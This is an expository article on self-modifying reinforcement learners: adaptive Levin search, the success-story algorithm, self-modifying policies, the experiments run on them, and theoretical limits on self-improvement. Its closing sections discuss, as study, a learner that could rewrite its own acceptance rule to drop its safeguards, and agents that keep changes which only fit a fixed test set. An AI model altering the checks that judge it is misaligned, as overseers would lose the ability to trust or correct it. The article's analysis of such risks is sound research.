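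Programs that share nothing with the solution become harder to find. One success makes such a program, also four instructions long, about 2.4 times less likely. If the same solution succeeds ten times in a row, the program becomes about 7,500 times less likely. A learner that has practised too long on one problem could therefore take far longer to solve a different one than a learner with no experience. Schmidhuber and colleagues added the success-story algorithm because, as they acknowledge, there is no proof that Adapt makes only helpful changes.

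In the combined system, each search ends with an evaluation, and only then does Adapt make its next change. Suppose each solution earns a reward of 1, and the first three searches take 1,000, 400 and 1,500 steps. After the second search, the average reward per step is 1/400 since the first change and 1/700 over the learner's lifetime, so the algorithm keeps the first change. After the third search, the average since the second change is 1/1,500, which is lower than the 1/950 since the first, so the algorithm undoes the second change. It keeps the first because 1/950 still exceeds the lifetime average of about 1/967.

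The algorithm can undo changes even before the learner solves a new problem. A search that reaches its maximum budget without success also triggers an evaluation. Because the failed search brings no reward, repeated failures remove one layer of changes after another. In the maze experiments, the combined system worked with every learning rate tested, while Adapt alone needed a small one.

Adaptive Levin search changes its own inductive bias, because the table determines which programs it tries first and for how long. It doesn't change how it revises that bias, since the formula for Adapt and the value of $\gamma$ stay the same. Schmidhuber's later *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes earlier ways of adjusting the table from experience as heuristic and prone to overfitting. In *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving*, Schmidhuber (2002) instead let the start of a program change the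 probabilities for the rest of it, by reusing code that had solved earlier tasks. In that design, no program gets more running time than its probability times the total search time.

### Many weak operations

In incremental self-improvement, the policy itself revises the bias. This makes it a self-modifying policy, as Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph define the term in *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies* (1997). Adaptive Levin search has no self-modifying policy, because its Adapt procedure is outside the table it changes.

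The learner in incremental self-improvement has two kinds of storage. Work cells contain ordinary numbers, including inputs from the environment. Program cells contain integers, which the learner reads as instructions or as their arguments. An instruction pointer marks the program cell where the next instruction begins. One version, which Schmidhuber and colleagues used for a series of function-learning problems, has seven work cells, 50 program cells and these seven instructions:

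| Number | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Add(a, b, c) | Adds the contents of work cells a and b and writes the sum into c |
| 1 | Sub(a, b, c) | Subtracts the contents of b from those of a and writes the result into c |
| 2 | Mul(a, b, c) | Multiplies the contents of a and b and writes the product into c |
| 3 | Mov(a, b) | Copies the contents of a into b |
| 4 | JumpHome | Returns the pointer to the first program cell |
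| 5 | IncProb(a, b, c) | Raises the probability of the integer c in program cell 7a + b |
| 6 | EndSelfMod(a) | Ends a run of changes and sets the wait before the evaluation |

The policy is a matrix that gives each program cell a probability distribution over the integers from 0 to 6. All the integers are equally likely at first. Suppose the pointer is at program cell 28. The learner draws an integer from that cell's distribution and gets 1, which stands for Sub. It then draws the arguments from the next three cells' distributions and gets 4, 2 and 6. It subtracts the contents of work cell 2 from those of work cell 4, writes the result into work cell 6, and moves the pointer to program cell 32. The same integer can be an instruction or an argument, depending on where the pointer is.

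The learner draws new integers every time the pointer reaches a cell, so it has no fixed program. It can keep a useful sequence of instructions only by making the right integer in each cell very probable.

### What one IncProb call does

IncProb is the only instruction in this version that changes the policy. Its first two arguments select a program cell, in the manner of a two-digit number in base seven, and the third selects an integer. IncProb raises the probability of that integer in that cell by 15% and then divides all seven probabilities by their new total, so that they add up to 1 again. A probability $p$ becomes

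$$p' = \frac{1.15\,p}{1+0.15\,p}.$$

With seven equally likely integers, $p$ is 1/7, or 0.143. The increase raises it to 0.1643 and the total to 1.0214, and dividing by the total gives 0.161. Each call therefore multiplies the odds, $p/(1-p)$, by 1.15. To reach a probability of 0.9, the odds must rise from 1/6 to 9, a 54-fold increase. This takes 29 calls, because 1.15 to the power of 29 is about 58, while 1.15 to the power of 28 is only about 50.

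Even if each program cell produces the right integer with a probability of 0.9, the learner gets a five-instruction program that takes up 20 cells right in only about 12% of attempts. The highest possible probability is 0.994, because each of the other six integers keeps at least 0.001. Reaching that limit takes about 49 calls, and the learner then gets the same program right in about 89% of attempts.

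The learner has no instruction for lowering a probability, so it has to raise the others. To cancel one mistaken IncProb call, it needs six more calls, one for each of the other integers in the cell.

The 1994 version that Schmidhuber described had stronger operations. It could lower probabilities as well as raise them, and read them into work cells. The learner also chose the size of each change. It supplied a number $s$ between 1 and 99, and the instruction for raising a probability set

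$$p \leftarrow 1 - \frac{s}{100}\,(1-p).$$

When $s$ is 10, a single call raises a value from 0.143 to 0.914, so good and bad changes alike can take effect immediately.

### Changes that alter later changes

Suppose the learner draws 5, 0, 0 and 5 from program cells 0 to 3. Because 5 stands for IncProb, these integers form the instruction IncProb(0, 0, 5), which raises the probability of the integer 5 in cell 0. The learner is then more likely to change itself again the next time it draws an instruction from that cell.

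A self-change can also affect the arguments of later self-changes. IncProb(0, 3, 5) raises the probability of 5 in cell 3, which supplies the third argument when an instruction begins at cell 0. A later IncProb call beginning at cell 0 is then more likely to raise the probability of 5 in some cell, which makes IncProb more likely if an instruction begins at that cell. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* describes its own, more flexible version, in which a self-change can alter how often later ones happen, which program cell they affect, which probability in that cell they affect, and by how much.

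The arithmetic is the same whether an integer stands for Add, IncProb or an argument, so the learner doesn't need a separate meta-level. It uses a single matrix instead of the stacked levels in Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis.

With these seven instructions, however, nothing the learner observes or calculates can affect which instruction it executes next or which probability it changes. JumpHome is unconditional, and IncProb takes its arguments directly from the program cells instead of looking up values in the work cells. The learner therefore can't carry out a rule such as "if the last reward was high, strengthen the instruction that came before it". It can only change how likely it is to make particular changes, and the success-story algorithm is the only part of the system that responds to reward. The 1994 version had conditional jumps and took the target and size of each change from stored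 values that the learner could calculate, so the learner could in principle build such a rule.

There is some evidence that changes of this kind survive. At one point in a 1994 experiment, 167 changes remained on the stack. Five of them had altered the probability of the same self-change instruction in the same program cell, which is hard to attribute to chance, although many other surviving changes were also concentrated in a few cells. Eight of the 167 had altered the probability of the instruction that ends a run of changes, but this is weak evidence, because that version had 19 instructions and random targeting would have produced about nine changes for each. The survival of these changes doesn't establish that they made the learner better at learning.

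### Ending a run of changes

The first IncProb call after an evaluation begins a run of changes, and EndSelfMod ends it. When learning starts, the two instructions are equally likely, so half of runs contain just one IncProb call and the average run contains two. If the learner makes IncProb three times as likely as EndSelfMod, the average rises to four.

A run can also serve as a single large change. If the learner repeats the same IncProb call 29 times before EndSelfMod, the next evaluation covers the whole increase in probability from 0.143 to 0.9. By influencing the length of its runs, the learner partly makes up for the fixed size of each increase. It can also combine changes that would do harm separately but help together, one of the reasons Schmidhuber gave in 1994 for letting it delay evaluation.

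The disadvantage is that useless or mildly harmful changes can survive alongside good ones. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* reports a likely case. One of its learners could add units to its own neural network, but often did no better than a learner with a fixed network. The paper suggests that the algorithm missed small harmful effects of the additions because they were made alongside far more useful changes in the same runs.

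After EndSelfMod, IncProb has no effect until the evaluation. The rewards until then all come from one unchanged policy, which makes them a fairer test of it. But if the run has cut off the learner's rewards, the learner can't make new changes to repair the damage before the evaluation.

The learner can set this wait to only about six or seven further rewards, because the argument of EndSelfMod can't exceed 6. If rewards arrive at random, the time needed to collect that many typically varies by about 40%, while a single IncProb call makes an integer at most 15% more likely. A single evaluation therefore can't reliably show whether one such call has helped. Later evaluations add evidence, but the learner can get a longer first test only by delaying EndSelfMod itself.

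Even if EndSelfMod had its minimum probability of 0.001 everywhere, a run would last only about 1,000 instructions on average, which is very short in a life of hundreds of millions.

### What stays fixed

In the 1997 version of incremental self-improvement, the designer chooses the instruction set, the 15% increase, the minimum probability and the acceptance rule, and the learner does not change them.

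The learner can combine instructions but cannot add new ones. The number of copies of each instruction determines how often the learner tries it at first. The basic learner in *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* had 39 instructions. Its designers made 22 of them copies of the two that raise or lower a probability, so that more than half of the instructions it drew at first would be self-changes.

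The minimum probability guarantees that the learner never completely stops exploring or changing itself. It also permanently limits reliability, since even a perfectly learned program of 20 cells fails in about one attempt in nine.

The learner can't change the acceptance rule. In the 1994 report, Schmidhuber calls this top level "unmodifiable". If the learner could rewrite the rule to accept everything, nothing would be left to undo that change. The claim that there is no separate meta-level is therefore true only of how the learner makes changes, because a fixed procedure outside the policy judges them.

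## Does self-modification help when the usual assumptions fail?

Schmidhuber and colleagues expected their methods to gain little in a simple maze where the learner can tell exactly where it is, because efficient methods for such problems already exist. They expected more gain in realistic environments, where standard methods fail. They write that the learner "cannot help getting better", in the sense that it will keep making changes and undoing the bad ones. This holds if its instructions allow some change that speeds up reward and no instruction's probability ever falls to zero.

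*Learning to learn with active adaptive perception*, by David Bossens, Nicholas Townsend and Adam Sobey, bases a similar claim on inductive bias. A learner with a fixed update rule cannot solve some environments, so one that can change how it perceives and learns should do better in unusual environments, especially if it has a long lifetime in which to find the right changes.

A self-modifying learner may beat a conventional one simply because it has better instructions, more memory or more computing time, so a win alone doesn't show that self-modification helps. The most informative comparison is with the same learner when its self-modification is switched off, but most of the experiments don't include this comparison.

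### A maze solved by program search

Random search did not solve the 952-field maze, which breaks the Markov assumption, within a billion steps. Neither did the two versions of Q-learning that could not tell the fields apart. Levin search solved it in 97,395,311 steps, finding a four-instruction program that follows a shortest path of 127 steps to the goal. The program runs the same sequence six times, walking forward to the fifth opening on the left and then turning left.

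This result is about program search, not self-modification. All instructions stayed equally likely, so the learner carried nothing over from one program to the next. The experimenters also returned it to the start before each program, so it didn't have to deal with a single uninterrupted life.

The methods also had different instructions. Levin search could use a jump instruction, which repeats an earlier part of the program, but the Q-learners and the random search could not. Without jumps, the same path takes up to 30 instructions in a row.

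The missing jump helps explain why one of the Q-learners failed even though it received its last five instructions as input, which was enough to represent the solution. It only had to keep walking to the next opening on the left, and turn there whenever its last four instructions had all been walks without a turn. But it had no practical way to find this rule, because it had to get a long sequence of instructions right along this path before receiving any reward. Levin search had to find only four instructions and the settings of two jumps. The maze has an unusually simple solution for its size, and Schmidhuber and colleagues present it as an example of a task that looks complex but is not.

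The Q-learner that could tell all the fields apart needed about 695,000 steps, while Levin search needed about 140 times as many. If a designer can give the learner better senses, that helps much more than switching to program search.

### A series of changing goals

Schmidhuber and colleagues ran a second maze experiment in which the learner does shift its own bias. This maze has 23 by 23 fields and seven goals, each further from the start than the one before. In the first of four stages, the learner has to find goals 1 to 4 in order ten times. Each later stage adds the next goal. The learner uses adaptive Levin search, which adjusts its probabilities each time the learner reaches a goal.

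The learner still cannot tell where it is, and the task changes three times during its life, so the environment is neither Markovian nor stable. But every program starts from the same position, so this experiment also keeps the usual resets.

The experimenters ran each method in two ways. In one, they made all instructions equally likely again at the start of each stage. In the other, the learner carried its experience over. The table gives the total number of steps over all four stages, with the best learning rate for each method.

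| Method | Probabilities reset at each stage | Experience carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Levin search alone | 1,670,000 | 1,820,000 |
| With the success-story algorithm | 1,050,000 | 873,000 |

Carrying experience over increased the number of steps the learner needed by about 9% without the success-story algorithm, but reduced it by about 17% with the algorithm. The algorithm did this by undoing most of the learner's changes to itself. When experience carried over, only 63 changes remained at the end, compared with 996 without the algorithm.

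The comparison at the best learning rates understates the success-story algorithm's practical advantage. The experimenters tried 95 rates, from 0.01 to 0.95. With the algorithm, the learner found every goal within 100 million steps at every rate. Without it, only small rates worked once experience carried over. A designer who cannot run 95 trials in advance has to guess the rate, and the algorithm makes a bad guess much less harmful. This is the clearest evidence from the 1990s that undoing self-changes protects a learner from its designer's mistakes.

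Most of the saved time, however, comes from adapting the probabilities, even without the success-story algorithm. Across the first rounds of the four stages, when the learner first meets each set of goals, plain Levin search needed about 39.4 million steps. Adaptive search needed 980,000, about 40 times fewer, and adding the success-story algorithm reduced this to 671,000.

Even with the algorithm, earlier experience could still slow learning. In the first round of the second stage, which added goal 5, the full system needed 345,000 steps with its earlier experience and 237,000 without it. Schmidhuber and colleagues suggest that the learner had practised too long on the first four goals. They do not report how much results varied between runs, and they did not test Q-learning or any other outside method on this series.

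### Learners that face other learners

In two further experiments, the environment changes because it contains other learners. Both use incremental self-improvement.

In the key-and-door task, two agents share an area of 600 by 500 pixels with obstacles. Agent A must find a key and open a door for agent B. B then goes through the door, finds a second key and opens a second door, after which either agent can reach the goal. Each can sense objects only up to 50 pixels ahead. Neither receives any reward until one of them touches the goal, which earns 5 for that agent and 3 for the other. From each agent's point of view, the environment is partially observable and also unstable, because its partner's behaviour keeps changing.

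At first the agents reached the goal about once every 300,000 instruction cycles. Within 130,000 trials, or about a billion cycles, the average trial had become 60 times shorter (mean of four runs). Schmidhuber and colleagues report that several versions of Q-learning could not solve the task.

The factor of 60 compares the experienced agents with the same agents before they had learned anything. It shows that they learned a difficult task, but not that they needed to modify their own learning to do so. A fixed procedure for adjusting the same probabilities might have worked too. The agents also had instructions for turning towards their own key, their door or the goal, so the designers had specified in advance which objects mattered. The 1997 paper mentions the failure of Q-learning in one sentence and does not say whether those learners had the same instructions.

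In the pursuit game, each of three agents is both predator and prey. An agent earns 1 for catching its prey and loses 1 when its predator catches it. The stacks of surviving changes tended to grow for all three agents, and Schmidhuber and colleagues attribute this growth to better and better strategies for pursuit and escape. They report no scores and no comparison with another method.

Growing stacks are weak evidence of skill in such a game. With these payoffs, the three agents' rewards always add up to zero, so their averages cannot all rise from one period to the next. All three stacks can still grow, because each agent measures its progress from its own checkpoints, which fall at different times. For example, one agent may do well while another does badly, and when the second agent later recovers, its stack may grow too. A match between late and early versions of the agents would have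 been a better test of improvement.

### Active adaptive perception

The learners of the 1990s had no component that could learn to recognise patterns. They either relied on instructions that looked for particular objects or had to build up perception from arithmetic on their work cells. Bossens and his co-authors developed active adaptive perception to fill this gap. It adds a neural network that the learner can consult and modify when it chooses. Incremental self-improvement controls the network.

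In the version that needs less computation, the network has no memory of its own. It receives eight numbers: the latest reward, four bits that show which neighbouring fields are free, the time, the size of the stack and the position of the instruction pointer. One instruction uses the network to choose a move, and another changes a single weight by a random amount. A variant of this learner can also add units and connections. The network has no training target, so only the success-story algorithm determines whether a change was good.

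The version that needs more computation contains a deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN), a Q-learner that uses a neural network instead of a table and has a recurrent layer that can retain information from earlier observations. DRQN stores its experience and trains repeatedly on random samples of it. The self-modifying policy decides when to hand control to this network, how long each turn can last, how much random exploration to allow, and which experience should end the turn. It also decides when to train the network and on how much data.

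The mazes break several of the usual assumptions. The learner observes only whether each of the four neighbouring fields is free. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. It then returns to a starting position without any signal that an episode has ended. No time limit ends an attempt when the learner is stuck in a dead end, so it can go for thousands of steps without a reward.

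All the mazes have 13 by 13 fields. In the ten easy ones, the shortest path takes 4 to 8 steps and the learner lives for 5 million steps. In the ten difficult ones, the shortest path takes 11 to 30 steps and the learner lives for 80 million steps. The starting position is either fixed or random. Each learner had two runs in every maze, or 20 runs per condition. The table shows the average reward over the learner's whole life as a share of the best possible.

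| Learner | Easy, fixed start | Easy, random start | Difficult, fixed start | Difficult, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRQN alone | 0.615 | 0.572 | 0.304 | 0.295 |
| Self-modifying policy with DRQN | 0.592 | 0.542 | 0.310 | 0.361 |
| Self-modifying policy with a small network | 0.325 | 0.308 | 0.069 | 0.054 |
| Self-modifying policy with a growing network | 0.312 | 0.314 | 0.056 | 0.050 |
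| Incremental self-improvement alone | 0.313 | 0.284 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| Random moves | 0.046 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Incremental self-improvement, the 1990s design, did poorly even in the kind of environment it was meant for. In the difficult mazes, it earned only about twice as much reward as random moves. DRQN, which has a fixed update rule, earned 13 to 14 times as much as incremental self-improvement. Adding a small network that the learner could modify raised the 1990s design's reward two- to threefold, a statistically significant gain, but it still earned far less than DRQN.

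DRQN had the highest scores in the easy mazes, although these break the same assumptions as the difficult ones. Only the self-modifying policy with DRQN came close, while the other self-modifying learners scored about half as much. The broken assumptions evidently harm DRQN less when even a learner with a poor policy soon reaches the goal again by chance.

### Getting stuck

In the difficult mazes, DRQN struggled mainly with corridors and rooms that lead away from the goal. Early on, it learned a nearly optimal path in four of the ten mazes but often got stuck in the others. When it is stuck, it fills its store of experience with moves that earned no reward. Training on these moves does little to help it find the way out, so it tends to stay stuck.

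The combined learner, in which a self-modifying policy controls DRQN, got stuck less often than DRQN alone. Every 10,000 steps, Bossens and his co-authors checked whether the learner had received any reward since the last check. In the difficult mazes, DRQN had received none in 20% of these intervals with a fixed start and 24% with a random one, compared with 5% and 3% for the combined learner. Early and midway through its life, the combined learner relied on the network for 70 to 90% of its moves near the goal, but for only 20 to 60% in the misleading corridors, where the network's suggested moves were poor. Elsewhere it used a rough directional preference stored in its instruction probabilities. It also explored more in the misleading corridors.

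This is the best evidence that self-modification can protect a deep reinforcement learner, but it is weak. Average reward does not differ significantly between DRQN and the combined learner in any condition, with p-values from 0.29 to 0.91. How often they got stuck differs significantly only for random starts (p = 0.033, compared with 0.094 for fixed starts). That is one of eight such comparisons with DRQN, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Whether DRQN got stuck also depended on the layout of the maze and not on the network's initial weights, so a second run in the same maze adds little evidence, and the 20 runs are closer to ten independent tests.

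The experiment also does not show why the combined learner escaped. Its pattern of network use suggests that it learned where the network was reliable. But taking control away from DRQN at random intervals might also break the cycle, and Bossens and his co-authors did not test this. They list several additions to DRQN that might help in such mazes, including exploration bonuses and methods that maximise average instead of discounted reward, but they did not test these either. A designer who knew about the problem might therefore have fixed it without self-modification.

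The comparison also depends on how time is measured. The success-story algorithm normally counts the learner's computing time, but this experiment counted only moves. DRQN took 40 to 50 days of computing to complete its life in a difficult maze. The combined learner took 20 to 25 days, and most runs of the less computationally demanding learners took 20 to 60 hours. DRQN received about five times as much reward per move as the self-modifying learner with the small network, but needed at least 16 times as much computing time, so the small-network learner received more reward per hour of computing. However, reward per move matters more for a robot whose movements take much longer than its calculations.

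### Tasks that pay differently

Each maze had a single task. In his doctoral thesis, Bossens examined sequences of tasks with different levels of reward and found a weakness in the success-story algorithm itself.

The algorithm treats a move to a task with lower rewards like any other lasting drop in reward. It therefore rejects changes that help on the new task, and may then undo the earlier changes that made the learner good at the old one. Bossens describes this as catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a system learns new ones. A move to a task with higher rewards makes useless changes look successful, which he calls overly eager learning.

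His remedy, lifelong SSA, keeps a separate clock and reward total for each task. It scores a change $e$ as follows:

$$\tilde V(e)=\sum_i w_i\,\bigl(V_i(e)-B_i\bigr)$$

Here $V_i(e)$ is the average reward per step on task $i$ since the change, $B_i$ is the learner's usual reward rate on that task, and $w_i$ is a weight, which Bossens set to 1 for every task the learner has met. If the learner has not worked on a task since the change, the algorithm uses the value from an earlier change. The algorithm then undoes every change made after the one with the highest score.

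If a change doubles the reward on a task with low rewards, it raises the average for that task and does not affect the values for the others, so it is kept. This happens because each task has its own clock. The baselines $B_i$, which Bossens calls crucial, cancel out in the formula as it stands because they are the same for every change at the time of comparison.

Bossens tested the method on sequences of 18 partially observable tasks, running each learner 18 times for 90 million steps per run. To keep the experiment simple, the self-modifying policy could adjust only the learning rate and exploration rate of a DRQN. The baseline was a DRQN with fixed settings, so this experiment does include a learner that cannot modify itself.

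The new rule preserved many more self-changes. The ordinary algorithm ended with an average of 20 items on its stack, while lifelong SSA ended with 1,405. A variant that also accounts for how much the reward on each task varies ended with 1,810. Under the ordinary algorithm, the stack tended to grow when the learner moved to a task with higher rewards and shrink when it moved to one with lower rewards (a correlation of 0.63). This pattern disappeared under both versions of lifelong SSA.

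Preserving self-changes did not clearly improve performance. Average reward per step was 0.019 with lifelong SSA, 0.017 with the variant, 0.015 with the ordinary algorithm and 0.016 with DRQN alone, and none of these differences was significant. Bossens also found no clear difference between the ordinary and lifelong algorithms in how much performance on a task declined after the learner had worked on others. He suggests that the benefits appear only in the long run. A simpler explanation is that the learner's skills were mostly in DRQN's weights, which were trained on a fixed schedule and which neither algorithm could restore. Keeping 1,400 changes to two settings would therefore not stop the network from forgetting a task.

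Lifelong SSA also requires information about which task the learner is facing. This reintroduces the kind of assumption the original method was designed to avoid, although Bossens expects that automatic task identification could supply the information.

### How good were the comparisons?

The conventional methods in these experiments were often weak baselines. For the 952-field maze, Schmidhuber and colleagues tuned their Q-learners only roughly, on smaller mazes, and did not compare Levin search with methods designed for partial observability. DRQN was a much stronger baseline, but it dated from 2015 and its designers intended it for episodic tasks.

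Choosing a different conventional learner can matter more than adding self-modification. Elsewhere in his thesis, Bossens gave the same 18 tasks to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another deep learning method with a fixed update rule. PPO limits how much each update can change the policy. Allowing for a 40% loss of performance, a single PPO policy could learn all 18 tasks, while a single DRQN policy could learn at most two. PPO learned more slowly, and DRQN did much better when it had a separate policy for each task. Still, switching to PPO greatly reduced forgetting, whereas adding lifelong SSA had not measurably reduced it.

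None of the experiments tested a self-modifying learner both when an assumption holds and when it fails, which would show directly whether it loses less performance than a conventional learner. Schmidhuber and colleagues made this comparison only for Q-learning, which they tested with full and with limited observation. The results therefore allow a comparison of self-modifying learners' scores in difficult environments, but not of how much performance they lose when an assumption fails.

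The test environments were also small. Khetarpal and colleagues wrote in 2020 that self-modifying policies were a very ambitious form of meta-learning and that researchers had not yet scaled them to deep reinforcement learning. Bossens had already connected such policies to a recurrent neural network, but the mazes gave it only four bits of observation at a time.

Part of the difficulty is that each evaluation provides little information. The version of active adaptive perception that needs less computation changes one weight at a time by a random amount, then learns only whether reward has risen since a series of such changes. This can work for a network with 20 hidden units, but modern networks have millions of weights or more. Bossens and his co-authors concede that the approach does not suit large-scale experiments. They suggest that the learner could instead modify a compact description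 from which the whole network is built.

The version that needs more computation avoids the problem by training DRQN in the usual way, using a formula to calculate the direction in which to change each weight. But the learner does not save the old weights on its stack before training, on the grounds that the training procedure already evaluates its own updates, so the success-story algorithm cannot undo those updates. In the self-modifying learner that came closest to matching or beating DRQN, this acceptance rule therefore did not control most of what the network learned.

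## What can be guaranteed when changes are judged by experience?

Even where the success-story algorithm controls every change, its guarantee covers only past reward: the average since each surviving checkpoint is higher than the average since the one before. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the learner may never find the best policy and that its reward may fall from one period to the next. They can't say how fast it will improve, because that depends on the environment and on the instructions it starts with. A learner that never changes itself also satisfies the criterion.

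### What survival proves

Suppose that reward is pure noise, evaluations come at equal intervals, and undoing changes takes no time. The first change the algorithm tests passes half the time, because the second stretch of life is as likely as the first to be the luckier one. Later evaluations remove most of these changes. The line through the surviving checkpoints is the lower edge of the reward graph, meaning the highest convex line that never rises above the total at any evaluation. A classical result about random walks gives the average number of straight segments in this edge after $n$ evaluations:

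$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$$

For 1,000 evaluations the sum is about 7.5. The first segment covers the time before the oldest checkpoint, so six or seven layers of tested changes survive on average. All of them are useless, yet the criterion holds after every evaluation. The algorithm is therefore good at removing useless changes, but a change that survives has not necessarily helped.

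Schmidhuber and colleagues reply that Q-learning has no guarantee of convergence in finite time either. They are right about Watkins and Dayan's theorem, but it does establish that the learner's estimates converge to the optimal values, whereas the success-story criterion doesn't identify any values or behavior that the learner will converge to. Theorists have also since proved an upper bound on the number of steps Q-learning needs to come within a chosen distance of the optimal values with high probability, given a Markov environment with finitely many states and thorough exploration. Schmidhuber and colleagues offer no comparable bound for their method.

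Their reply is stronger where the Markov assumption fails. In the two-cell world, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a Q-learner will earn more than 0.5 per step. The success-story criterion still applies there, but it would also apply to a learner that earned 0.5 per step for its whole life.

### Why no learner improves everywhere

No acceptance rule can guarantee improvement in every possible world. Suppose a learner has seen ten yes-or-no outcomes and must predict the eleventh. For every world in which the answer is yes, there is another with the same first ten outcomes in which the answer is no. If all worlds count equally, every prediction method is right half the time. The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this argument. It also applies to self-changes, because for every world in which a helpful change keeps helping, there is another in which it starts to do harm.

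Schmidhuber and colleagues' condition for transfer between problems is that the solutions have something in common, which leads to a similar conclusion. Knowing the first solution must make the second one shorter to describe, but few strings have descriptions much shorter than themselves. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits. A description that is more than ten bits shorter has at most $n-11$ bits, and there are only $2^{n-10}-1$ of these. Each can stand for only one string, so fewer than one string in 1,000 can be shortened by more than ten bits. This limit holds for any programming language, although the choice of language affects which strings can be shortened.

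Almost all sequences of solutions therefore have no regularity for a learner to exploit. But both arguments weight every conceivable world equally, and a learner only has to cope with the one it is in. Schmidhuber and colleagues call our universe "highly atypical and regular". Their large maze is regular in this way, because a program of four instructions describes a path of 127 steps. The theorems rule out a guarantee for all environments, but a learner may still do well in regular ones.

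Regularity alone is not enough either. Schmidhuber and colleagues note that even when two solutions share a lot of information, extracting it may take longer than a fresh search.

### How selection misleads

Even in a regular environment, a learner can mistake luck for improvement. Suppose it tries 50 changes 100 times each, and each change has a true success rate of 50%. The measured rates will typically differ from 50% by about 5 percentage points. The highest of the 50 is usually more than twice that far above 50%, so the best-scoring change will appear to succeed about 61% of the time. On 100 fresh trials, its expected success rate is 50% again. With 10,000 trials per change, the best-scoring change would appear to succeed about 51% of the time.

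Many self-modifying agents make this mistake repeatedly because they keep any change that raises their score on a small, fixed set of test problems. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured the effect in small language models that revised their own instructions for solving school mathematics problems. Each revision had to raise the score on the same 40 problems, and the study then tested the accepted revisions on 120 new problems. When no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied randomly, the agents accepted 13 to 21 revisions per run, and 72 to 100% of these brought no gain on the new problems. The most fragile agent's score fell by 4.9 percentage points.

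Useless revisions don't always do much damage. In another experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction that the agent could remove. The mid-sized model also accepted useless revisions, but its accuracy improved as much as it did under a stricter rule.

The success-story algorithm is less prone to this error because it retests surviving changes as new rewards arrive. However, the lucky rewards that first got a change accepted remain in that change's average, and they lose influence only as more time passes since the change.

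### Limiting what the learner can become

More test data reduces the noise, but a learner that can keep enlarging its own range of possible behaviour may eventually fit any amount of data by chance. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when learning remains possible for such a system. They distinguish five things an agent may modify:

| What changes | Example | Effect on the range of possible predictors |
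|---|---|---|
| Update rule | A different step-size schedule | None; it affects only how the learner searches |
| Representation | New features or a longer memory | Can enlarge it |
| Architecture | More layers or a new tool | Depends on the representation that results |
| Computing machinery | A different kind of computer | None if the machines are equivalent, but losing memory can make learning impossible |
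| Selection and approval of changes | A stricter acceptance rule | Limits which predictors the learner can reach |

A predictor here is a fixed rule that gives an answer for each input. Wang and colleagues consider the family of all predictors that the learner could reach through changes its own decision rule would accept. They measure the size of this family by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. For yes-or-no answers, this is the largest number of inputs for which predictors in the family can produce every possible pattern of answers.

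A rule that accepts every number above an adjustable threshold has a VC dimension of 1. The threshold can be set to accept or reject any single number, but no threshold accepts the smaller of two numbers and rejects the larger. A table with a separate yes-or-no entry for each of 1,000 inputs has a VC dimension of 1,000. If a maze learner chose between only two moves, a table for its 37,449 possible histories would have a VC dimension of 37,449. If the learner could keep lengthening the history it remembers, the dimension would have no limit.

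A family of predictors that can produce every pattern on the available examples can fit them perfectly even when there is nothing to learn. Wang and colleagues prove that learning is guaranteed if and only if the reachable family has finite VC dimension. A guarantee here means that some number of examples, the same for every source of data, is enough to get close to the best predictor in the family with high probability.

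They acknowledge that this applies a classical theorem to a new object, and their contribution is the choice of which family of predictors to measure. Limiting each representation separately would not be enough, because a learner that can switch between an unlimited number of predictors may be able to fit any pattern, even though each predictor alone has a VC dimension of 0.

Learning can still succeed without the guarantee. Wang and colleagues point out that large neural networks often generalise far better than worst-case theory predicts. They also prove that a self-modifying learner can cross the boundary, but only under strong assumptions. The learner must value extra capacity for its own sake, and it must always have a change available that adds capacity without worsening its fit to the data.

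### What the two requirements cost

Wang and colleagues propose a rule that keeps the learner within the boundary. A change must keep the learner inside a family whose VC dimension is at most $K$, which the designer fixes in advance. It must also reduce the error rate on a separate validation set by at least

$$2\varepsilon_V + \tau, \qquad \varepsilon_V = c\,\sqrt{\frac{K+\ln(1/\delta_V)}{n_V}}.$$

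Here $n_V$ is the number of validation examples, $\delta_V$ is the accepted probability that the validation scores are misleading, and $\tau$ is the true improvement the designer wants from each change. The measured error rates before and after a change may each be off by up to $\varepsilon_V$, so $\varepsilon_V$ is counted twice. With high probability, every accepted change lowers the true error rate by at least $\tau$.

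The paper doesn't state the constant $c$. If $c$ is 1, the capacity limit is 100, the error probability is 5% and there are 10,000 validation examples, then $\varepsilon_V$ is about 0.101. A change must therefore reduce the measured error rate by more than 20 percentage points, even if the designer would accept a smaller improvement. A learner with an initial error rate of 50% could make at most two such changes, and a learner that starts at 15% could make none. Lowering the required reduction to 2 percentage points would take a million validation examples.

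The margin is so wide because it covers every predictor in the family at once. This lets the learner reuse the same validation set for any number of changes, including ones it devises after seeing earlier results. If the designer had listed 50 candidates in advance, a standard bound would require a gain of only about 4 points from the same 10,000 examples.

### Protecting the rule and its assumptions

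A learner that can rewrite its acceptance rule can remove the limits that make the guarantee valid. Wang and colleagues therefore require that the rule be unchangeable, that something outside the learner enforce it, or that any change to the rule keep the same capacity limit. The last option leads to a regress, because whatever checks the change also needs protection. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem.

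Designers of recent agents generally don't let the agent change the rule that judges its changes. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes an agent that can edit the software around its language model, but not the safeguards or the check that limits what it may edit. The success-story algorithm is a partial exception, because its test is fixed but the learner influences when the test takes place.

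The theorems also assume that examples are independent and come from one unchanging source. A reinforcement learner's experience satisfies neither condition, because its actions and policy changes affect what it observes next. The results therefore do not directly cover the learners in the earlier maze experiments, and Wang and colleagues accept that such data would need different mathematical tools.

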